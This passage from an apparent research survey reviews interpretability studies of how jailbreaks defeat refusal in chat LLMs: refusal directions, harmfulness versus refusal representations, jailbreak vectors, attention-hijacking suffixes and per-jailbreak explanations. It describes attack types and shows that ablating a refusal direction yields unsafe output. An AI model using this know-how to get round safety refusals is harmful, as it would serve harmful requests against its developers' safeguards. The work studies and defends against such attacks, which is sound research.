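Before anyone had measured this excess systematically, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a trained direction can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their example is a toy network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden state has three numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

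With an input of 1, the state is (1, 0, 1). Copying from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally changes the state to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third number would have given the same output, but the experimenter never changed that number. The disconnected first number differs between the two inputs, and copying along this direction used that difference to make the dormant second number nonzero.

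Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They trained one direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average, and a larger one makes the wrong name score higher.

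| Part copied | Feed-forward, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, the effect mostly disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying everything slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the three figures were similar. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was largely faithful to the model's computation. When they replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to use it.

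In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, objected that the test of removing the disconnected part rejects the right answer along with the wrong one. They applied the test to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. That number's direction also has a part that cannot affect the output. Without that part, copying from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives.

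They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The feed-forward direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. The percentage measure can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, this counts as a reduction of about 50%, even though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so three contributions of this size could together change the answer.

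The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues considered a similar reading, in which the layer contains two meaningful signals that cancel out. They thought this unlikely because their argument implies that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and exactly cancelling signals in all those layers would be surprising.

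We don't have to decide what counts as an illusion to measure the mediated share of a jailbreak's effect. A jailbreak changes the whole state at once, so two signals that cancel in an ordinary run pass nothing on to later layers. If copying a whole component has no effect, that component does not carry the attack, even if copying one direction inside it has a large effect. However, this comparison can't show that a direction is genuine. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole state.

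### States the network never produces

Copying part of a state can also create a combination that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both natural states, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The same could happen when an experimenter gives a roleplay prompt the refusal position of its plain version.

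Grant and colleagues found such departures with several common methods, including DAS and patching along a difference of means. They call a departure harmless if later layers are insensitive to it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't detect. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. One that leaves the final output unchanged is harmless to a claim about that output, but it may undermine a claim about what an intermediate layer does. Grant and colleagues added a training objective that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate.

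This does not identify which departures are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes that as an open problem, because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Checking the size of the patch isn't enough either. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that copying along one direction never moves a state further than copying all of it, but can still activate an unused pathway.

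### Comparing a direction with the whole state

The practical baseline is the effect of copying the whole state at the same layer and token. This requires no training or choice of direction, and only a few extra runs. The intervention is still not perfectly natural, because at a partial cut the copied state sits among tokens from the other prompt. It can also miss an effect that the jailbreak spreads over many tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also copying one other region of the same layer and measuring what the original site adds.

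Suppose a jailbreak raises the non-refusal rate by 0.85. Restoring the whole state at the last token of the prompt lowers the rate by 0.60, and restoring only the refusal direction there lowers it by 0.50. The direction accounts for 59% of the total effect, but 83% of the effect removed by restoring the whole state at that token. Most of the remaining effect lies outside that token's state, so searching for further directions within it could add little.

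If restoring the direction had removed 0.70, the extra 0.10 would be an effect that restoring the whole state at that token does not produce. If restoring the whole state had removed nothing, success with the direction would show only that intervening there can make the model refuse.

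## If one direction controls refusal, do jailbreaks work through it?

The idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing one direction comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but work on refusal still usually starts from their result.

To compare candidate directions quickly, they calculated the log-odds that the first token of the reply was one that usually begins the model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose removal lowered these log-odds most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make refusal likely on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction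 from the last few layers might merely stop the model from writing "I".

They then tested the chosen direction on new prompts. Removing it made the models refuse fewer of 100 harmful requests and produce unsafe content. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on general knowledge and reasoning. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of these abilities changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

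The Llama 2 models were a partial exception. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction permanently by editing the weights, and a classifier judged how often the replies were harmful:

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
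| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's request, contains explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt in place, Llama 2 70B almost never gave harmful content even when no component could write along the refusal direction, so something other than that direction must have prevented it. Further tests suggested that the wording of the guidelines was not the whole explanation, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts.

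### Two different claims

These experiments strongly support the claim that removing the direction can make a model comply, but they don't establish that a particular jailbreak works by reducing activation along that direction. That would require evidence that the jailbreak reduces this activation, followed by the restoration and transfer tests.

These steps are necessary even if a model can't refuse without the direction, because an attack can leave activation along the direction high and prevent refusal by interfering with a later step in the model's computation. The forced opening in Kwon's study, for example, left every state in the prompt unchanged.

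Arditi and colleagues examined one jailbreak, an optimised suffix, on one model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions in three forms: unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and the refusal direction. This is the state's component along the direction divided by the state's length. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and with the random suffix, but dropped to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised suffix.

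Cosine similarity can drop while the position along the direction stays the same. A state with position 3 and length 5 has a cosine of 0.6. If a suffix adds unrelated content that doubles the length to 10, the cosine falls to 0.3 although the position is still 3. The random suffix partly controls for this. Better evidence comes from the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. Their output along it also fell sharply, and their attention shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix.

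There is good evidence that this suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction in this model, and a plausible account of how. It is less certain that the drop caused the model to comply. The removal experiments make this likely, but they set activation along the direction to zero at every layer and token, whereas the suffix reduced it to roughly the level seen with harmless prompts at the one token measured. Arditi and colleagues did not restore the direction while the suffix was present, so their data don't show how much of the suffix's effect depends on it. They list testing only one model and one suffix among their limitations.

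### More than one direction

The same 2024 experiments did not show whether a model has only one direction that works this way. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained a direction instead of computing it by averaging states. The training had three goals: removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should not change the model's answers to harmless requests.

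They then trained sets of mutually perpendicular directions. If b₁ to bₙ are the directions in a set, the aim was for every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

to control refusal as well. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions sampled from a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. The decline was steeper in smaller models.

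Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. Removing one at an early layer doesn't change the state's position along the other at that layer, but later layers may use the first to compute the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a direction perpendicular to the difference of means weakened the difference of means in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

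Training under this condition still produced several directions whose removal caused harmful compliance far more often than removing random directions did. Each additional direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together increased the success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that they trained all the directions to reproduce the same target replies, which they had generated by intervening on the difference of means.

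They also asked whether a prompt alone could change the model's activation along one of these independent directions. They optimised suffixes both to obtain an agreeable opening and to lower this activation. The suffixes lowered it substantially and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. An input can therefore change the activation, but the drop may not have caused the success, since the search also rewarded the agreeable opening. The result also doesn't show whether jailbreaks designed without the goal of lowering the activation change it at all.

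### Does the direction belong to one layer?

Arditi and colleagues took each model's refusal direction from one layer and removed it at every layer. Another method is to compute a separate difference of means for each layer and remove it only at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, both methods stopped refusal on 97 of 100 harmful requests, measured by string match. Leaving out layer 12, the source of the strongest single direction, gave 98. Intervening at layer 12 is therefore unnecessary, even though its direction works throughout the model. Removing the layer 12 direction at every layer also lowered the log-odds of refusal more than removing the separate directions did.

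This could mean that the layers hold redundant copies of refusal, each able to take over from the others, but there is a simpler explanation. Whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream arrives at layer 13, and if the two layers' directions are similar, removing layer 13's direction deletes most of it. Skipping one layer in a long series of removals would then make little difference even if there were only one signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B that removing difference-of-means directions from several layers worked no better than removing one, which fits this explanation. A test of redundancy would have to leave the later layers alone and check whether they rebuild the signal, as backup components do in other tasks.

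### Refusals of different kinds

A refusal direction also depends on which refusals go into the average. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of prompt. Some involve safety, such as requests for help with crimes. Others contain questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as human, or benign requests that it wrongly refuses. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for each pair of categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

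Steering with these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each half. At the strengths they selected for Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% of the prompts the model should refuse and 93% of the rest. Differences between directions would be hard to see so close to 100%, but weaker steering also produced broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left Qwen 7B's refusal rates at 50% and 47%. The wording of the refusals also differed, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing confusion or reminders that the model is not a person.

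Removal made the categories look less alike. The table gives the percentage of normally refused prompts, pooled across categories, that stopped producing a refusal:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety category | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Most effective single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the mixture works far better than any single category. Averaging across categories keeps what they share and tends to cancel what is specific to each, so this result suggests a shared component that the separate estimates capture poorly. The low safety figures are harder to interpret, because Joad and colleagues report elsewhere that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with 1.8% unless that pool contains few safety refusals. Arditi and colleagues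 also obtained much larger effects on Qwen 7B, using only harmful requests and a direction selected for its effect when removed.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few features from a long list. They found a small core of features active across many kinds of refusal and a larger set active in only one or a few. Steering with an average of ten refusal features again raised refusals on both harmful and benign prompts.

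The safety categories matter most for jailbreaks, because an attack on a harmful request has no obvious need to change activation along a direction for incomplete questions. But the comparison shows that a jailbreak could lower activation along one measured "refusal direction" while barely changing it along another, depending on the prompts used to find each direction.

### Refusal when a model can use tools

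All of these directions come from conversation. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the same harmful requests in conversation and with an instruction to use tools, such as functions that send messages or modify files. All eight refused less often when instructed to use tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% when instructed to use tools.

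Showing the model the tool definitions had a consistent effect, even with an instruction to reply in ordinary prose. The definitions accounted for 23% to 88% of the total drop, depending on the model and the system prompt. A system prompt that only encouraged the model to act as an agent had no consistent effect.

The models still encoded that the requests were harmful. A harm direction found in conversation still separated harmful from benign requests when tools were present, with an AUC of 0.758 to 0.913. The harm directions found in the two settings were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71. Rodríguez and colleagues also looked for neurons (individual units in the feed-forward layers) that contributed more to the harm reading in one setting than in the other. In all seven models with a conventional architecture, switching off a setting's own neurons weakened its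 harm reading more than switching off the other setting's neurons. They did not find this consistently for attention heads.

The largest difference came after the models had assessed harm. Requests had to register as considerably more harmful on the harm direction for the models to refuse them with tools than in conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues infer that having tools changes how the model turns its assessment of harm into a refusal.

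This is less informative about the refusal direction. In conversation, most of the models refused nearly every request, leaving too few examples of compliance to estimate that direction reliably, so the main analysis uses a harm direction instead. The two settings also required different measures, with a judge model assessing the conversational replies and a script checking whether the tested model had called the relevant tool. Even so, a result about refusal in conversation may not apply to the same model with tools.

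### Many directions, one control

Many directions don't necessarily mean many mechanisms. Suppose later layers add a state's positions on two perpendicular directions, a and b, and the model refuses if the sum is above 5:

| | a | b | a + b | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 3 | 3 | 6 | refuses |
| Harmful request, a removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | complies |
| Harmful request, b removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | complies |
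| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | 2 | complies |
| Harmless request, 4 added to a | 5 | 1 | 6 | refuses |
| Harmless request, 4 added to b | 1 | 5 | 6 | refuses |

Directions a and b each switch refusal off and on, and so does every direction between them, so they form a two-dimensional cone. Removing a leaves b at 3, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing either alone. In a state with thousands of numbers, where removing one direction hardly changes the length, a and b could also pass the test of representational independence. Yet the model controls refusal through a single quantity, the sum of a and b. Representational independence shows that two directions do not affect each other, but both may still affect the same quantity.

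A single control could also produce the higher threshold that Rodríguez and colleagues observed. If a were the harm reading and showing the model its tools lowered b from 3 to 1, the model would refuse only at harm readings above 4, rather than above 2. A change in the control itself would produce the same outward behavior.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) provide the most direct evidence for a shared control in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They obtained refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways: by a difference of means, by training on replies that showed the desired behaviour, and by training on pairs of better and worse replies. The directions were not very similar, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. For each direction, they estimated which connections between the model's components carried the effect of steering to the reply, and kept the smallest set that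 reproduced at least 85% of that effect. For the difference of means, this set contained about a tenth of the connections.

When Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller set of connections for one direction with a larger set for another, the overlap was consistently around 90% or more. They then steered with one direction while letting its effect pass only through the connections found for another, and most of the effect remained. Random sets of connections twice as large transmitted less than 10% of the effect. The directions also shared some of their most important numbers. In Llama 3.2 3B, setting all but 9 of the 3,072 numbers in the difference of means to zero reduced its success on one set of harmful requests by only about 5%.

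This is good evidence that different-looking directions can work through the same mechanism. But all three directions were designed to control the same behaviour at the same layer, and the experiment did not include the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues. It also traced the effects of steering rather than those of a jailbreak, which may act on a different part of the mechanism. Preventing steering from changing which tokens the attention heads attended to reduced its performance by only 8.83% on average, so steering mostly changed the information the heads passed on. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied did change which tokens the heads attended to. These were different models, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an attack works through the same steps as a steering vector.

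### How to tell a shared control from separate mechanisms

Removing directions one at a time is not enough to show whether refusal depends on the sum of a and b or on either one separately. If a model refused whenever either a or b was above 2, removing one would leave refusal intact and only removing both would abolish it, which would distinguish this model from one that uses the sum. But experiments report rates over many requests. Removing a might stop 40% of refusals because a contributes to all of them, or because 40% of requests depend on a and the rest on b. Checking which requests change under each removal would help, although requests near the threshold would change under either removal if there were a shared control.

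A stronger test is to record the suspected control's value on an ordinary harmful request, then remove *a* while holding the control at that value. If the model goes back to refusing, *a* works through the control. If the model still complies when the same test is run on *b*, then *b* can affect refusal without going through the control. Repeating the circuit swap with representationally independent directions would provide similar evidence.

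The control has to be a small part of the model, well before the output. Everything that affects the output passes through a complete cut such as the readout, so all mechanisms would appear to be shared there.

A direction that reliably switches refusal off can fail to bring it back under a jailbreak, even when the attack works entirely through one quantity that the direction helps to set. Suppose an attack in the example lowers both *a* and *b* from 3 to 1, giving a sum of 2, and the model complies. Restoring *a* alone raises the sum only to 4, so the model still complies and the restoration test attributes none of the effect to *a*. Lowering *a* alone on the plain request also gives a sum of 4, so the model complies and the transfer test attributes the whole effect to *a*. Restoring the sum itself to 6 makes the model refuse again.

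## Do different jailbreaks change the same representations?

A jailbreak could stop a model from refusing by making it represent a harmful request as harmless, or by suppressing refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure harmfulness and refusal separately. This is difficult because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of request mixes both properties.

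### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. They compared the internal states of Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the instruction and the reply.

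At each token, they averaged the states for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless requests. They then scored each exception by which average it resembled more:

score = cosine with the refused harmful average − cosine with the answered harmless average

At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template that follows the instruction, they grouped instead by whether the model refused (in Llama 2, only in later layers). Deleting those template tokens reduced refusal of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and by smaller amounts in the other two models. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

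Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1, but adding either direction to the model's activations on harmless requests could cause refusal. In Llama 3, with each direction added at its best layer, the refusal rate was 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction.

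To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. This paired a judgment of harm with an agreeable word and a judgment of harmlessness with a word typical of refusals. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

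This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. If adding the refusal direction made a request seem slightly more harmful to the model but pushed it strongly towards the word "No", the answer would still be "No". Neutral answer labels, such as A and B, would remove this ambiguity.

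Harmfulness may also be too varied for one direction to represent well. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A jailbreak could therefore change how the model represents one kind of harm without moving its activations much along a general harmfulness direction.

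### How attacks differ on the two measurements

Zhao and colleagues measured refusal and harmfulness scores under three kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, persuasion, and ready-made jailbreak prompts with a slot for the request. The suffixes and ready-made prompts generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score enough for the request to register as harmless.

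They also built a detector from the harmfulness score, which classifies a prompt as harmful if its average score across layers is above zero. Its results on jailbreaks that had succeeded show how often each kind of attack left the request registering as harmful:

| Successful attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Ready-made prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
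| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Most requests still registered as harmful in two of the three models, even under persuasion. Nearly half of the ready-made prompts registered as harmless in Qwen2, but none did in the other two models. So the kind of attack doesn't by itself determine whether a request registers as harmful.

In July 2026, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, reported three patterns in Llama-3.1-8B. They took a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the same two tokens as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then measured where successful jailbreaks fell along each direction at layer 27, where the two are well separated:

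| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | high | low |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | negative | high |
| Request hidden in a coding task | low | low |

The rewriting attack is hard to explain if jailbreaks work by lowering refusal, because the model complied while its position on the refusal direction remained high. This result also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary, which lists suppression of the refusal direction as a feature of successful attacks. The model's position on the refusal direction at this late layer may not control the reply, or its low position on the harmfulness direction may matter more. Chua and colleagues did not set either position back to its value for the plain request, so their measurements don't show whether either explanation is right.

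The pattern is also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer shown, the persona and rewriting attacks both scored moderate to high on both directions, but in a comparison across layers, the rewriting attack's harmfulness was reported as negative in both models. The coding attack looked much like a benign prompt in both models.

Chua and colleagues also averaged the states over the first 32 tokens of each reply. For the persona and rewriting attacks, these averages were high along directions for harmful content and refusal, even though the rewritten prompt had registered as harmless. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But by that point the reply itself contains harmful text, which could produce the high values however the model had interpreted the request.

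Fine-tuning the models to activate both directions together on harmful requests reduced the rewriting attack's success rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 47% to 6%, and the coding attack's from 35% to 29%. The smaller drop for the coding attack is consistent with its having scored low on both directions, which left the training little to strengthen. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rewriting attack's success rate to 4.7% without linking the directions, so the improvement doesn't show that this attack worked by separating harmfulness from refusal.

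### One jailbreak's vector against another jailbreak

The evidence for a common mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven chat models, all released in 2024 or earlier. For each effective type, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states for jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests, measured at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. This average is the type's jailbreak vector.

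They then subtracted one type's vector at every token while the model processed jailbreaks of its own and other types, using only examples that had previously succeeded. The table gives the average percentage that still succeeded. The third column uses the same vectors with their component along a harmfulness direction removed, and the last uses a random vector of the same length as the jailbreak vectors:

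| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Without the harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |

Subtracting almost any jailbreak vector stopped almost any jailbreak. Even the vector from optimised suffixes, which are unreadable strings, stopped attacks written in ordinary language. Random vectors also stopped some attacks, but sometimes by making the reply drift off topic. Removing the harmfulness component made the jailbreak vectors much less effective in every model except MPT 7B, where it made little difference.

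Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism, and that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of it in most of the models. However, a vector can stop an attack that works in a different way. Take the simplified model from the previous section, which refuses when the sum of two quantities, *a* and *b*, is above 5:

| | a | b | a + b | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
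| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 6 | refuses |
| Suffix attack | 0 | 3 | 3 | complies |
| Persuasion attack | 3 | 0 | 3 | complies |
| Persuasion attack, suffix vector subtracted | 6 | 0 | 6 | refuses |

The suffix lowers *a* by 3, so subtracting its vector raises *a* by 3. This restores refusal under the persuasion attack, which did not change *a*. The result shows that *a* and *b* affect the same decision, but the two attacks share no internal change.

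The similarity between the vectors is separate evidence. They would be perpendicular in the simplified model, but Ball and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models most susceptible to jailbreaks. The vector for translation into Italian, an unsuccessful attack, was much less similar to the rest. Some of the similarity could come from the format, since many jailbreaks surround a short request with extra instructions. Removing the harmfulness component reduced the similarity only slightly but made the vectors much less effective in most models. Much of what the vectors share may therefore have little to do with restoring refusal.

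Subtracting the vectors also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models and by 16 points in Qwen1.5 14B. The subtraction stopped nearly every attack in Qwen1.5 14B, but part of that success could be because it disrupted the model more generally.

Ball and colleagues also found that a larger drop in harmfulness didn't mean a more successful attack. Jailbreaks based on poems and on distracting questions tended to lower harmfulness most, yet the poems succeeded on only 32.7% of requests to Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, one persona prompt lowered harmfulness less than other jailbreaks but succeeded on about 96% of requests. This suggests that something besides harmfulness matters, but Ball and colleagues averaged the drop over successful examples only, whereas the success rate covers all requests. A jailbreak that works on a third of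 requests could therefore show a large average drop even if it hardly lowers harmfulness on the rest. Comparing successes and failures within each type of jailbreak would be a better test.

### What passes from a suffix to the reply

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how optimised suffixes, one kind of jailbreak, affect a model's reply. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they generated 1,200 suffixes and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. A trained classifier scored the replies for harmful content, so success here means harmful compliance.

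One study took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix in every layer. This almost always made the attack fail, while blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the prompt or reply did so only occasionally. When the model was forced to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of successful attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than get the model to begin its reply agreeably.

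Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the same route in the other direction by matching 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instructions. The failed prompts had either a random suffix or an optimised one that hadn't worked. The researchers ran each failed prompt but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply increased the proportion slightly.

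This resembles a transfer test, with a failed attack in place of the plain request. But the experiment copies every attention output at all the template tokens, across all layers, which is far more than one direction. Copying this much also guarantees part of the result. The template tokens are identical in both prompts, and information from the rest of the prompt can reach them only through attention, so copying all their attention outputs reproduces their states from the successful run, including the readout that determines the first token of the reply. The rest of the reply usually became harmful too, which is informative because its tokens could still attend to the failed suffix.

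Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. Optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and successful ones greatly reduced the contribution of the harmful instruction. Arditi and colleagues observed a similar shift of attention in Qwen 1.8B. Optimised suffixes therefore differ from at least one other kind of jailbreak at this stage of the computation.

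A narrower intervention supports the same account. In each model, Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On one set of prompts, this lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 9.3% in Gemma 2 2B, 16.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

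### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, May 2026) introduced LOCA, a method for finding out why a particular jailbreak worked. LOCA starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. Its candidate directions are the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer.

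LOCA estimates, for every token and feature in the jailbroken prompt, the effect of setting the state's position along that feature to its value on the plain request. It makes the change that should bring the probabilities for the reply's first token closest to those on the plain request. It then recalculates the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats the process up to 20 times.

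Kumar and Ahuja drew their prompts from a collection of 10,800 attacks generated by 35 methods. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and the jailbreak succeeded, which left 225 for Llama-3.1-8B. They applied LOCA to four models:

| Model | Where the changes brought back refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | layer 36 onwards | 9 |
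| Qwen3 8B | layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | by layer 10 | 12 |

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods, which they adapted to the same task. One, by Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), selects features by how much they raise a later state's position on the refusal direction. The other, by Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), selects features by their effect on next-token probabilities. Both often failed to restore refusal within 20 changes. Both methods average their estimates over tokens and choose all the features at once, and LOCA performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja gave it these properties.

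"Refusal" here means that the reply's first token matched the first token of the reply to the plain request. This can be misleading when the reply to a jailbreak starts with the same word as a refusal but then complies, or when the jailbreak asks for other content before the harmful part. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replies to both prompts began with the same word in about 10% of eligible pairs. Kumar and Ahuja also checked complete replies for 50 Llama examples after all 20 changes, and LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the other methods. This supports the comparison between methods, but it doesn't show that six changes are enough to produce a complete refusal.

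LOCA restores values from the plain instruction, so it has to match that instruction's tokens to the jailbreak prompt's. The two prompts differ in length, so LOCA stretches or shortens the plain instruction to fit. Matching the tokens at random worked about as well. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the plain instruction carry similar safety information. If so, the intervention may add a general signal of harm rather than undo what the jailbreak changed at a particular token.

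One detailed example combines a persona prompt with a request for illegal goods. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, two changes restored refusal by strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to requests for code. At layer 3, restoring refusal for the same jailbreak required five changes, several of which were hard to interpret. The last one, unexpectedly, strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. The explanation of a single jailbreak can therefore depend heavily on the layer and on how well researchers understand the features.

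### A minimal set is not an average mediator

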